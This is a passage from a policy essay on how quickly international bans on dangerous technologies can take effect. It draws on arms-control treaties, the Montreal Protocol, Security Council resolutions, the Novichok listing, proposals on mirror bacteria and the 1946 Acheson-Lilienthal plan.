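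The Montreal Protocol set a better condition for taking effect. It required eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, so the treaty could not start without the main users, but no small state could delay it. The first version was also modest, halving CFC use in stages. States agreed to full phase-outs later, once manufacturers had substitutes.

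A dispute within the United States delayed the ban on biological weapons. The Senate would not approve the ban until the government had settled whether the older Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, covered tear gas and herbicides. That took until December 1974. Nobody in the dispute was defending biological weapons, which suggests that the ordinary process of ratification can delay even a ban with little opposition by two years.

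### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took less than four years to be signed, partly because it did not require inspections. Britain had proposed separating biological from chemical weapons, and President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, before any treaty existed. Trager thinks that some powerful countries found biological and chemical weapons less useful than others they had, so checking compliance seemed less essential. The chemical weapons ban did include inspections, because armies thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield than biological ones.

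The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing the convention, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became the cover for the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths the authorities blamed on contaminated meat.

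The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. The convention lets members take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, seventeen years after the ban came into force. In terms of the second inequality, detection alone took longer than breakout, and nobody had the means to carry out the later steps.

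Signatures alone are therefore weak evidence that a ban has worked. Trager thinks the convention still had some effect, because only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists could no longer admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be sure what states would have built without the treaty. But a norm that leaves one great power with a secret arsenal is a poor defence against anything resembling a black ball.

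The Biological Weapons Convention is still weak. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), using figures from 2019, reports that it had a support unit of three people and no verification system, and that negotiations to create one had failed in the early 2000s. The chemical ban's agency had around 500 staff and a budget of about €70 million, but even those resources did not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017.

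The comprehensive test ban, by contrast, is not in force, yet North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025. The interim duty that countries accept by signing may have helped. But the established nuclear powers had already carried out about two thousand tests and had little need for more, so the treaty does not fully explain why testing was so rare.

### Why rivals refuse inspectors

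Bans without inspection are easy to sign but also easy to break. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments resist inspections because inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to reassure one side but not so much that it endangers the other. The paper rejects the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect.

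They set this out as a bargaining model with two states. One of them may try to arm in secret, and the other can respond with war or an arms race, or offer a deal that rewards restraint. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state will not arm in secret if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which limits the reward the deal can offer. G is what a cheat gains by acquiring the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

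A small rise in a cheat's chance of success can make a deal impossible, as an invented example shows. Let S be 8, G be 50 and k be 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitoring has to catch at least 44 per cent of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 14 per cent, monitoring has to catch 71 per cent. Suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than 60 per cent would reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack. A deal is then possible when the chance of success is 10 per cent, but not when it is 14 per cent.

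Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a technically advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when no one else has any. A complete ban is therefore the hardest limit to verify, and it becomes harder as the technology gets quicker to build or harder to tell apart from civilian work.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States demanded complete access to Iraq's suspected weapons sites while also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so inspections could also expose how he was protected. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at these sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that weapons existed,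 and war followed in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain opposed the inspections this would have required, partly because it feared revealing how little war material it had stockpiled. During the Cold War, satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without on-site inspections. Mobile missiles were harder to limit, and the first negotiations over intermediate-range ones, from 1980 to 1983, failed. A later round succeeded after the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

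Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but it doesn't measure how much arming the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases to vary in period and type of weapon, not at random, and governments had other reasons to refuse limits. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance of the international system. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) puts the question of why adversaries negotiate at all before the technical problem of checking an agreement.

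Still, the theory fits the test-ban and chemical talks well, and it suggests how a world authority might help. An impartial inspector could look everywhere but report only whether a state was complying, which would in principle remove the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman add that both sides would have to trust the inspector to report honestly and keep spies out, and Iraq had good reason not to.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

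*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed quantitative studies of how well treaties involving more than two countries work, across all fields of policy. Co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

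Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

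That last finding can be reconciled with Coe and Vaynman, who put monitoring at the centre of arms control, because in their model monitoring deters cheating only if detection leads to a loss. If nobody will punish a cheat, S does not work as a threat and better inspectors don't deter cheating. The Sverdlovsk leak fits this reading, since it raised suspicion but brought no consequences, and the programme ran for another decade.

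The synthesis is weaker evidence about catastrophic weapons than its title suggests. A finding of no significant effect can mean either that a treaty failed or that the studies could not detect its success, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied many treaties too little. States also choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to separate the effect of joining from their reasons for joining. A ban on a weapon that nobody has used is especially hard to assess because success means that nothing happens. When almost every state joins a treaty, there are also few outsiders to compare with the members. An Earth.Org article, *Lessons for COP30*, treats the Montreal Protocol as a notable exception to the failure of environmental treaties and credits it with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did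 not join, a penalty of the kind that Hoffman and colleagues found to matter.

Treaties negotiated by smaller groups tended to have larger effects, perhaps because a text that has to satisfy everyone ends up weaker. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them at signing rather than at ratification or later. Poirier suggests that the attention surrounding negotiations may change behaviour more than the law does. If so, a ban might begin to work before it enters into force, as the comprehensive test ban apparently did, though it might also weaken as the attention fades.

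### Bans made before use

Most of the bans in the table dealt with weapons that armies had already used or tested. The main exception is the protocol on blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, and the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study what such weapons would do. Governments adopted the ban in October 1995. It was the first since the nineteenth century to outlaw a weapon before any army had used it on the battlefield.

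States outlawed blinding lasers after they had been invented but before they spread. In 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable one for sale, and the US Army was developing another, which the Pentagon cancelled as the negotiations ended. The protocol is also weaker than its reputation suggests. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not to develop or keep them, and it has no inspectors. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people by accident.

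Armies thus gave up a weapon they hardly needed and kept the lasers they valued. The same convention covers autonomous weapons but has not banned them. Rhodes and Kemp report that the great powers have shown little interest in restricting them, and Trager thinks some states expect the weapons to become very useful.

When the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in 1967, no state had put a nuclear weapon into orbit, and none is known to have done so since. Both superpowers had missiles that could reach their targets without being stationed in orbit, so they too gave up little by accepting the ban. The restraint may not last. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

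An older attempt to ban poison gas failed badly. In 1899, before modern armies had used such gas, the Hague peace conference banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread it. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. Germany argued that cylinders were not projectiles. The drafters had banned only the delivery method they could foresee, and a government under pressure found another one. Within months both sides were using gas.

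### Mirror bacteria

All of these bans came after the technology existed. Biologists are now trying to ban a technology, mirror bacteria, before it exists. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things use only one. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism with all such molecules reversed.

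In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists, including some who had hoped to create a mirror bacterium, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should. Two National University of Singapore scientists explain why in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so they would probably fail to respond properly to a mirror bacterium, which might then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it either. Much of this is extrapolation, and nobody could confirm some of it without making the organism. The benefits of making one seem very small.

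As at Asilomar, the warning came from scientists in the field itself. It also came early, since the group estimated that the capability was at least a decade away, though the Singapore scientists think the time left may be shorter than people first believed. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made from non-living components, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It was neither a mirror cell nor fully alive. Advances in AI could also speed up the work.

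In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The largest response so far came on 20 July, when the United States Government (2026) adopted a policy on high-risk biology that cuts off federal funding for the most dangerous research. The definition of such research explicitly includes creating mirror organisms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions that break the rules can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years.

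A funding rule is much quicker to make than a treaty, but private laboratories that take no federal grants can largely ignore it, as can laboratories funded by other governments. As of autumn 2026, no binding worldwide ban on mirror life existed. Eleven days after the date of the American policy, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses to mirror life and that few people outside specialist circles had heard of it.

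The Biological Weapons Convention applies to biological agents whatever their origin or method of production, so a member that built mirror bacteria as a weapon would already be in breach. It does not prohibit scientists from creating them for a peaceful purpose, such as research into the origin of life.

If a government proposed a treaty in January 2027 and it moved at the median pace of six years and seven months, it would enter into force in August 2033, sixteen months before the end of the decade that the scientists allowed in 2024. At the pace of the chemical ban, it would enter into force in 2054. Estimates of the warning time also vary widely. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports that experts expect mirror life could become possible within the next few decades.

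Waiting for clearer evidence would be unusually dangerous with mirror organisms. *Mirror Life* (2026), from the policy institute RAND, argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because knowledge of how to reproduce and modify a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. There might be few signs that anyone was close, and the first successful experiment could be the catastrophe. It recommends starting with the main scientific powers, especially China, and relying on openness, because the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work.

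In some respects, mirror bacteria are easier to ban than the weapons in the table. No army has them, no industry sells them, and much of the relevant research takes place in laboratories with few military secrets, so inspections should expose less than at a missile base. But some governments might come to believe they could control mirror bacteria as a weapon.

Agreeing on what to ban may be harder than agreeing on the aim. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and doctors already give dialysis patients a drug built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. The techniques used to make such molecules also bring a mirror cell closer. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to watch. Banning only the finished organism would let laboratories develop everything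 up to the last step, while a ban that started much earlier would block useful drugs. The Singapore scientists suggest tightening scrutiny in stages as research combines more of the necessary capabilities, and revising the boundaries as the science develops.

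## Ways to make binding law faster

Much of the delay in past bans came from waiting for ratification. *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* argues that states increasingly take on obligations through collective decisions, some of which do not need each state's consent. The table compares four ways of putting an obligation into effect without waiting for every state to ratify a new treaty.

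| Device | Who decides | Vote needed | When it binds | Who can escape | Timed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | The Council's 15 members | Nine in favour and no permanent member against | At once | No UN member, but a permanent member can block it | 17 days after the attacks of September 2001 |
| Ozone-treaty adjustment | All parties | Two thirds, including majorities of both developing and industrialised countries | Six months after notification | States outside the treaty | About 14 months from proposal (2007–08) |
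| Change to the chemical-weapons lists | An executive council, then all members | No objection within 90 days, or otherwise a decision of the full conference | 180 days after notification | States outside the treaty | Almost 20 months from proposal (2018–20) |
| Provisional application | Each state for itself | None | On the date the state accepts | Any state, by giving notice | 24 days after a sarin attack (Syria, 2013) |

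All four methods depend on an earlier treaty. The Security Council gets its powers from the UN Charter of 1945, and the chemical-weapons procedure exists only because governments had spent decades negotiating a convention. Of the four, only the Security Council would be available for a new technology that no existing treaty covers.

### The Security Council as a legislature

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 in a three-minute meeting on the night of 28 September 2001, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures against threats to peace.

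Much of the drafting was already done. Governments had adopted a treaty against the financing of terrorism in December 1999, but only four states had ratified it. The Security Council took several of the treaty's main obligations and imposed them on all states. Its resolution orders states to punish terrorist acts but leaves out a difficult part, the definition of terrorism, so each government could apply its own. A ban on a technology would have to define what it bans, because otherwise laboratories and inspectors would not know what was illegal.

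Resolution 1540 is closer to a ban on a technology. President George W. Bush asked the Council for it in September 2003, and the Council adopted it unanimously seven months later, on 28 April 2004. It requires every state to prohibit non-state groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed for them. This is the kind of rule needed against Bostrom's lone attacker, and it binds even countries that have not joined the weapons treaties. But it does not limit states' own arsenals, which helps explain why all five permanent members could vote for it.

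Many governments did little to carry out these orders. Soon after Resolution 1373 passed, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, predicted that many states would change as little as possible. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who chaired the committee overseeing the resolution, described the committee's role as monitoring and analysis, not law enforcement. Under Resolution 1540, the Council asked states for first reports within six months, but twelve years later 17 had not sent one. If any competent laboratory could make a pathogen, 17 countries without working controls might be enough to defeat a ban on it.

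The veto is a more serious limit. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution that urged states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, where the Outer Space Treaty already forbids them. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia, which the United States suspected of developing such a weapon, vetoed the resolution. The Council can therefore outlaw a technology within weeks if all five permanent members fear other people having it, but not if one of them wants it for itself.

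### Adjusting the ozone treaty

Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without giving any single state a veto. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them.

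The double majority gives blocs a veto. If 150 developing and 40 industrialised countries voted, 20 industrialised countries could defeat a proposal that the other 170 countries supported. The parties have always agreed on adjustments without a vote, but a lone holdout presumably bargains less stubbornly because it knows that the others could outvote it.

In 2007 the parties sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), manufacturers' temporary replacement for CFCs. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) describes how nine countries brought a total of six proposals to Montreal. Delegates spent the week arguing, mostly in a small closed group, over money and the baseline years for measuring cuts. On Friday evening they agreed to a later baseline, which many developing countries wanted, in exchange for larger cuts, and promised that an international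 fund would cover developing countries' extra costs. The deal brought the main deadlines forward by ten years, to 2020 for industrialised countries and 2030 for developing ones.

IISD (2008), an environmental research institute, reported that the new limits became binding on all parties on 14 May 2008. That was less than eight months after the meeting and about 14 months after the deadline for proposals. Earlier adjustments also took about eight months to become binding once the parties had agreed to them. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) were agreed on 29 June 1990 and took effect on 7 March 1991. Those in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) were agreed in December 1995 and took effect in August 1996.

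The quick procedure does not cover new chemicals. To add one, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted an amendment in Beijing in 1999, and by September 2007, 132 of the 191 had ratified it. The treaty can therefore tighten rules quickly only for known dangers. A black-ball technology would probably be new, so a similar treaty would be slow to deal with it.

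### Adding Novichok to the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker way to deal with new substances. Its annex lists chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection, and *Article XV* sets a timetable for changing the list. Any member can propose a change, which the head of the convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has 60 days to evaluate. The OPCW's Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within the next 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after notification. If any member objects, the matter goes to the next conference of all members. Without an objection, the process takes about a year even if everyone uses all the time allowed.

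In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces what followed. In April, Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the annex, but nobody formally proposed a change until 16 October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so jointly. The Executive Council approved their proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia had meanwhile proposed its own additions, which the Council rejected in February. On 9 April, a few days before the period for objections ended, Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one.

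The conference adopted both on 27 November, after Russia modified its list. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Without the objections, the Western proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after the other members accepted its alternative proposal. The right to object thus let Russia bargain over the changes and delay them, but not veto them.

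The OPCW had been much slower to recognise the danger. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, described the agents in a 2008 book. Its scientific advisers considered them in 2011, but Kelle reports that they had no information to confirm his claims. Published accounts disagreed even about the chemical structures. The advisers could not say exactly what to list until someone had used one of the agents.

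The new list was soon out of date. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several listed chemicals but was not on the list. Using it was still illegal because the convention also prohibits any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. The list mainly determines what members must declare and what inspectors look for. Combining a general ban with a changeable list avoids the loophole in the 1899 ban on gas projectiles.

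Members also had to change their own laws. Australia, for example, amended its chemical-weapons and import regulations in time for the June deadline, according to its foreign ministry's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. A member already working with the new chemicals at an undeclared facility had until 2 October 2020 to report it, and inspectors would visit only after that.

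### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Governments can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and promised to apply it immediately rather than wait the usual 30 days. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally entered into force for Syria.

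This case depended mainly on the threat of force, and both the treaty and its inspectors already existed. For a new ban, provisional application would remove the wait for ratifications but not the negotiations before it. Each government would also have to agree to it, and could normally end it by giving notice. Russia did so in 2009, after applying the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy investment, for almost 15 years without ratifying it. Some constitutions prevent a government from applying a treaty before parliament has approved it.

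Negotiators sometimes include a provision for provisional application, which lets countries apply an agreement before it enters into force. A draft of the 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty, circulated by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, had an article on this. The final version let each party decide whether to apply the new limits early.

### Would a world legislature be faster?

In the invented pathogen example, the standing authority needed four months for agreement and entry into force. The ozone treaty's procedure, the closest real equivalent, took about 14. With ten months for recognition and twelve for implementation, a ban under that procedure would take 36 months, exactly the warning time. The ban would be about six months late at the pace of the Novichok change and more than a year early at the pace of Resolution 1373. Provisional application of the ordinary treaty would still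 leave it ten months late, because the negotiations alone take two years.

A world government could in principle act as fast as the Security Council without needing the consent of five particular states. But countries that feared being outvoted would probably demand protections before joining, such as a double-majority rule like the ozone treaty's or a court that could strike down laws. Each protection would give opponents of a ban another chance to delay it.

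Emergency powers in federal states can greatly shorten the process. In the 2010s, drug makers evaded American law by slightly altering the structure of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. On 29 December 2017 the Drug Enforcement Administration gave notice that it would temporarily ban the whole class of fentanyl-related substances, and the ban took effect 39 days later. Congress did not make it permanent until July 2025, partly because critics feared it would obstruct medical research and bring long sentences for people caught with harmless variants. Repeated extensions kept the temporary ban in force for the seven years in between.

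The US Environmental Protection Agency had no such shortcut for asbestos. It announced in 1979 that it intended to restrict the material and issued a ban on most asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 an appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, until 2024. The process took this long even though nobody disputed the federal government's authority to ban asbestos and scientists had known for decades that it caused cancer.

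Exemptions can take years as well. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the ozone treaty's parties accepted as critical. The EPA invited applications for the 2005 exemptions in May 2002, according to the D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court. An earlier opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* says that teams of biologists and economists reviewed each application. The US government sent its request to the treaty's secretariat in February 2003. The parties could not reach agreement in November 2003 and had to hold an extra meeting in March 2004. The EPA issued its rules in December 2004, 31 months after inviting applications, and an environmental group sued.

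In August 2006, after the year in question had ended, the D.C. Circuit held that the parties' decisions on exemptions were not law that the EPA had to obey. It suggested that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions. *The New International Law Makers* (Wiersema 2023) describes many decisions of this general kind, which treaty conferences make without every member's consent and without letting dissenters opt out. The ruling shows that such decisions can lose much of their force in a national court.

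The European Union deals with this problem by making its regulations apply directly in the courts of every member. It can also legislate quickly. In March 2021 the European Commission proposed a common COVID-19 certificate for travellers, and the regulation applied across the union from 1 July, 15 weeks later. Most governments wanted the certificate because it helped reopen tourism, so this is weak evidence of how fast the EU would ban something that one large member valued.

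A world legislature would therefore be much faster than treaties if its constitution included emergency powers and its laws applied directly in national courts. Without these provisions, a ban that hurt a powerful industry or bloc could take as long as the asbestos ban, which took longer than most of the treaties.

### Standing bodies for new technologies

Trager proposes permanent, well-funded international bodies, short of a legislature, that would monitor emerging technologies and propose responses before the technologies spread. He thinks governments should stop treating each dangerous technology as a separate problem, because they will face more of them and the same difficulties recur each time. The analysis is complex, and states struggle to agree. In some cases, he thinks, the bodies should propose rules for technologies that do not exist yet, such as cheap machines that would let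 almost anyone print genes.

Trager argues that timing matters because it is easier to stop a capability from spreading than to destroy it afterwards. He expects some responses to fall short of a ban. Since arms control rarely limits the power of powerful states, he suggests that a few states might keep advanced autonomous weapons, help prevent others from getting them, and offer security guarantees in return to the states that go without. The nuclear powers have a similar arrangement. This approach would work poorly for a black-ball technology if even one careful holder could set off the catastrophe by accident.

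Trager also wants governments to weigh uncertain dangers differently. Debates over autonomous weapons often focus on whether armies will develop effective countermeasures. He thinks the better question is how confident anyone can be that they will. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, he argues, even a fairly small chance of failure can justify restrictions until people know more. This standard would help a standing body act before the evidence was complete, but it would also lead to more restrictions that later proved unnecessary.

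The ozone treaty and the OPCW suggest what such a framework could achieve. The ozone treaty has permanent panels of scientists and engineers, and its parties must base adjustments on the panels' assessments. In 2007 the technical panel recommended a faster HCFC phase-out, and the parties agreed to one at the same meeting. The OPCW also had permanent scientific advisers, but they could not confirm reports of a weapon that a government might be hiding. A standing body is likely to recognise a danger sooner when the relevant research is public.

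Trager's main example, the fruitless talks on autonomous weapons, is a problem for his proposal. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a standing framework that lets governments add new protocols. The same framework had produced the ban on blinding lasers, so the different results probably owe more to what governments wanted than to the framework. A permanent body that can only propose rules would save time in recognizing problems and drafting rules, but it would leave the decision with the states that have the most reason to refuse.

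### Bans that start automatically

States could also agree in advance on a ban that would begin automatically when a chosen measurement reached a certain level. In the first inequality, agreement and entry into force would then take no time once the danger appeared. The pathogen ban would need only the 22 months for recognition and implementation, or less if the measurement replaced a long argument about whether the danger was real.

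Switzerland has used such a trigger for its tax on heating fuels. The law set emissions targets and required the tax to rise if the country missed them. In 2020 emissions from these fuels were 31 per cent below their 1990 level, short of the required 33 per cent, so the tax rose by a quarter in January 2022. The increase took effect even though voters had narrowly rejected a stronger climate law in June 2021.

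The Security Council adopted a different kind of trigger for Iran in a 2015 resolution. A party to the nuclear agreement could complain of a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to stop them. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. The sanctions returned automatically a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

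A technology ban would need a trigger that people could measure reliably, but measuring even a simple physical quantity can cause disputes. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, using a formula based on tests in Nevada. The rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock beneath the main Soviet site, so the formula made Soviet tests look larger than they were. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists disagreed. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides agreed on better measurements.

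Kilotons at least measure what the treaty limited. For a technology that does not exist yet, states would have to choose a proxy, as in proposals to restrict AI by the computing power used to train it. For mirror bacteria, one possible trigger is the first working mirror ribosome, because a mirror cell would need one to build its proteins. But mirror ribosomes could also make useful drugs, so many scientists would oppose this trigger. A laboratory would also have a reason to hide its success if it knew that success would shut down the field. And researchers might find a way to make a mirror cell that the drafters had not considered.

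Setting the trigger early gives more time but causes more false alarms. If an authority watches 50 technologies and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of setting off a ban by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken ban in a year is about 64 per cent. After several mistaken bans, governments would probably start to ignore the system, as Hanson fears they would ignore experts who warned too often. The authority could reduce the damage by making the first step a temporary pause that lapses unless scientists confirm the danger, much as the American fentanyl order would have lapsed without action by Congress.

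Governments may find a trigger easier to accept years ahead, when none of them knows which country will be leading. As the measurement nears the limit, the leading country will know its position and may prefer to leave the treaty. If it can leave on six months' notice, as members of the Mine Ban Treaty can, and sees the limit coming a year ahead, it can be out before the ban begins. The notice period would have to be longer than a state's advance warning of the trigger, and even then the state could leave illegally.

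## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under one owner

A ban that becomes law quickly can still fail if a state breaks it before anyone notices. In 1946 the American government proposed to deal with this danger by having an international body own almost everything needed to make an atomic bomb. The United States was then the only country with the bomb, so the plan also tested whether a state would give up a decisive weapon before its rivals caught up.

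The United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy in November 1945. In December the Soviet Union agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission on the subject, and James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, needed a policy to present to it. A committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, began work on 7 January 1946, according to Acheson's covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The committee relied on consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, did most to shape the consultants' report, which Acheson sent to Byrnes on 17 March.

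### Why the consultants rejected inspection

The simplest plan would have let each country keep control of its own mines and reactors. Each country would promise not to make bombs, and inspectors would check that it kept its promise. The consultants began with this idea but soon gave up on it as the main safeguard, according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of their steps. Both need uranium, and a reactor that runs on natural uranium produces plutonium whether its owner wants electricity or bombs. Inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what the owner intended, or notice small thefts from a large, legal flow of material. Inspecting a country's whole industry thoroughly enough would place an unbearable burden on it. The consultants also doubted that an agency that only did policing could find staff who understood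 the technology well enough and kept up with it.

The consultants therefore changed what would count as a violation. Only an international Atomic Development Authority could lawfully mine uranium or run a dangerous plant. If its geologists found anyone else doing so, they would not need to ask why, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The consultants thought a secret programme large enough to be a threat would involve so many big and unusual operations, from the mine to the bomb, that no country could hide it.

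They also listed six criteria for any adequate plan. One, which closely resembles the second inequality, required the plan to give clear and reliable danger signals early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. Another required that a country such as the United States still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed. The plan also had to be flexible enough to deal with dangers nobody had discovered yet.

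### What the Authority would own

The consultants divided atomic energy into dangerous activities, which the Authority would carry out itself, and safer ones, which it would license or leave alone. The table is based on the chapter on the Authority's functions, which is also on Atomic Archive.

| Activity | Who could do it | How the Authority would keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority only | Owns or leases the deposits and keeps surveying for new ones |
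| Running large reactors and separation plants | The Authority only | Owns the plants and everything they produce |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Does the research itself |
| Running small reactors for research or for making radioactive materials | States, under licence | Approves research-reactor designs, leases the fuel and sends staff to visit |
| Running power reactors | States, under licence, after some years | Checks the designs and visits often |
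| Purifying and using radioactive isotopes | Anyone | None needed |

Although the Authority was meant to abolish bombs, the consultants wanted it to have a monopoly on bomb research. That way it would be the first to learn if some other material could also make an explosive, and could extend its controls in time. The drawback is that the Authority would have collected the world's most dangerous knowledge in one place.

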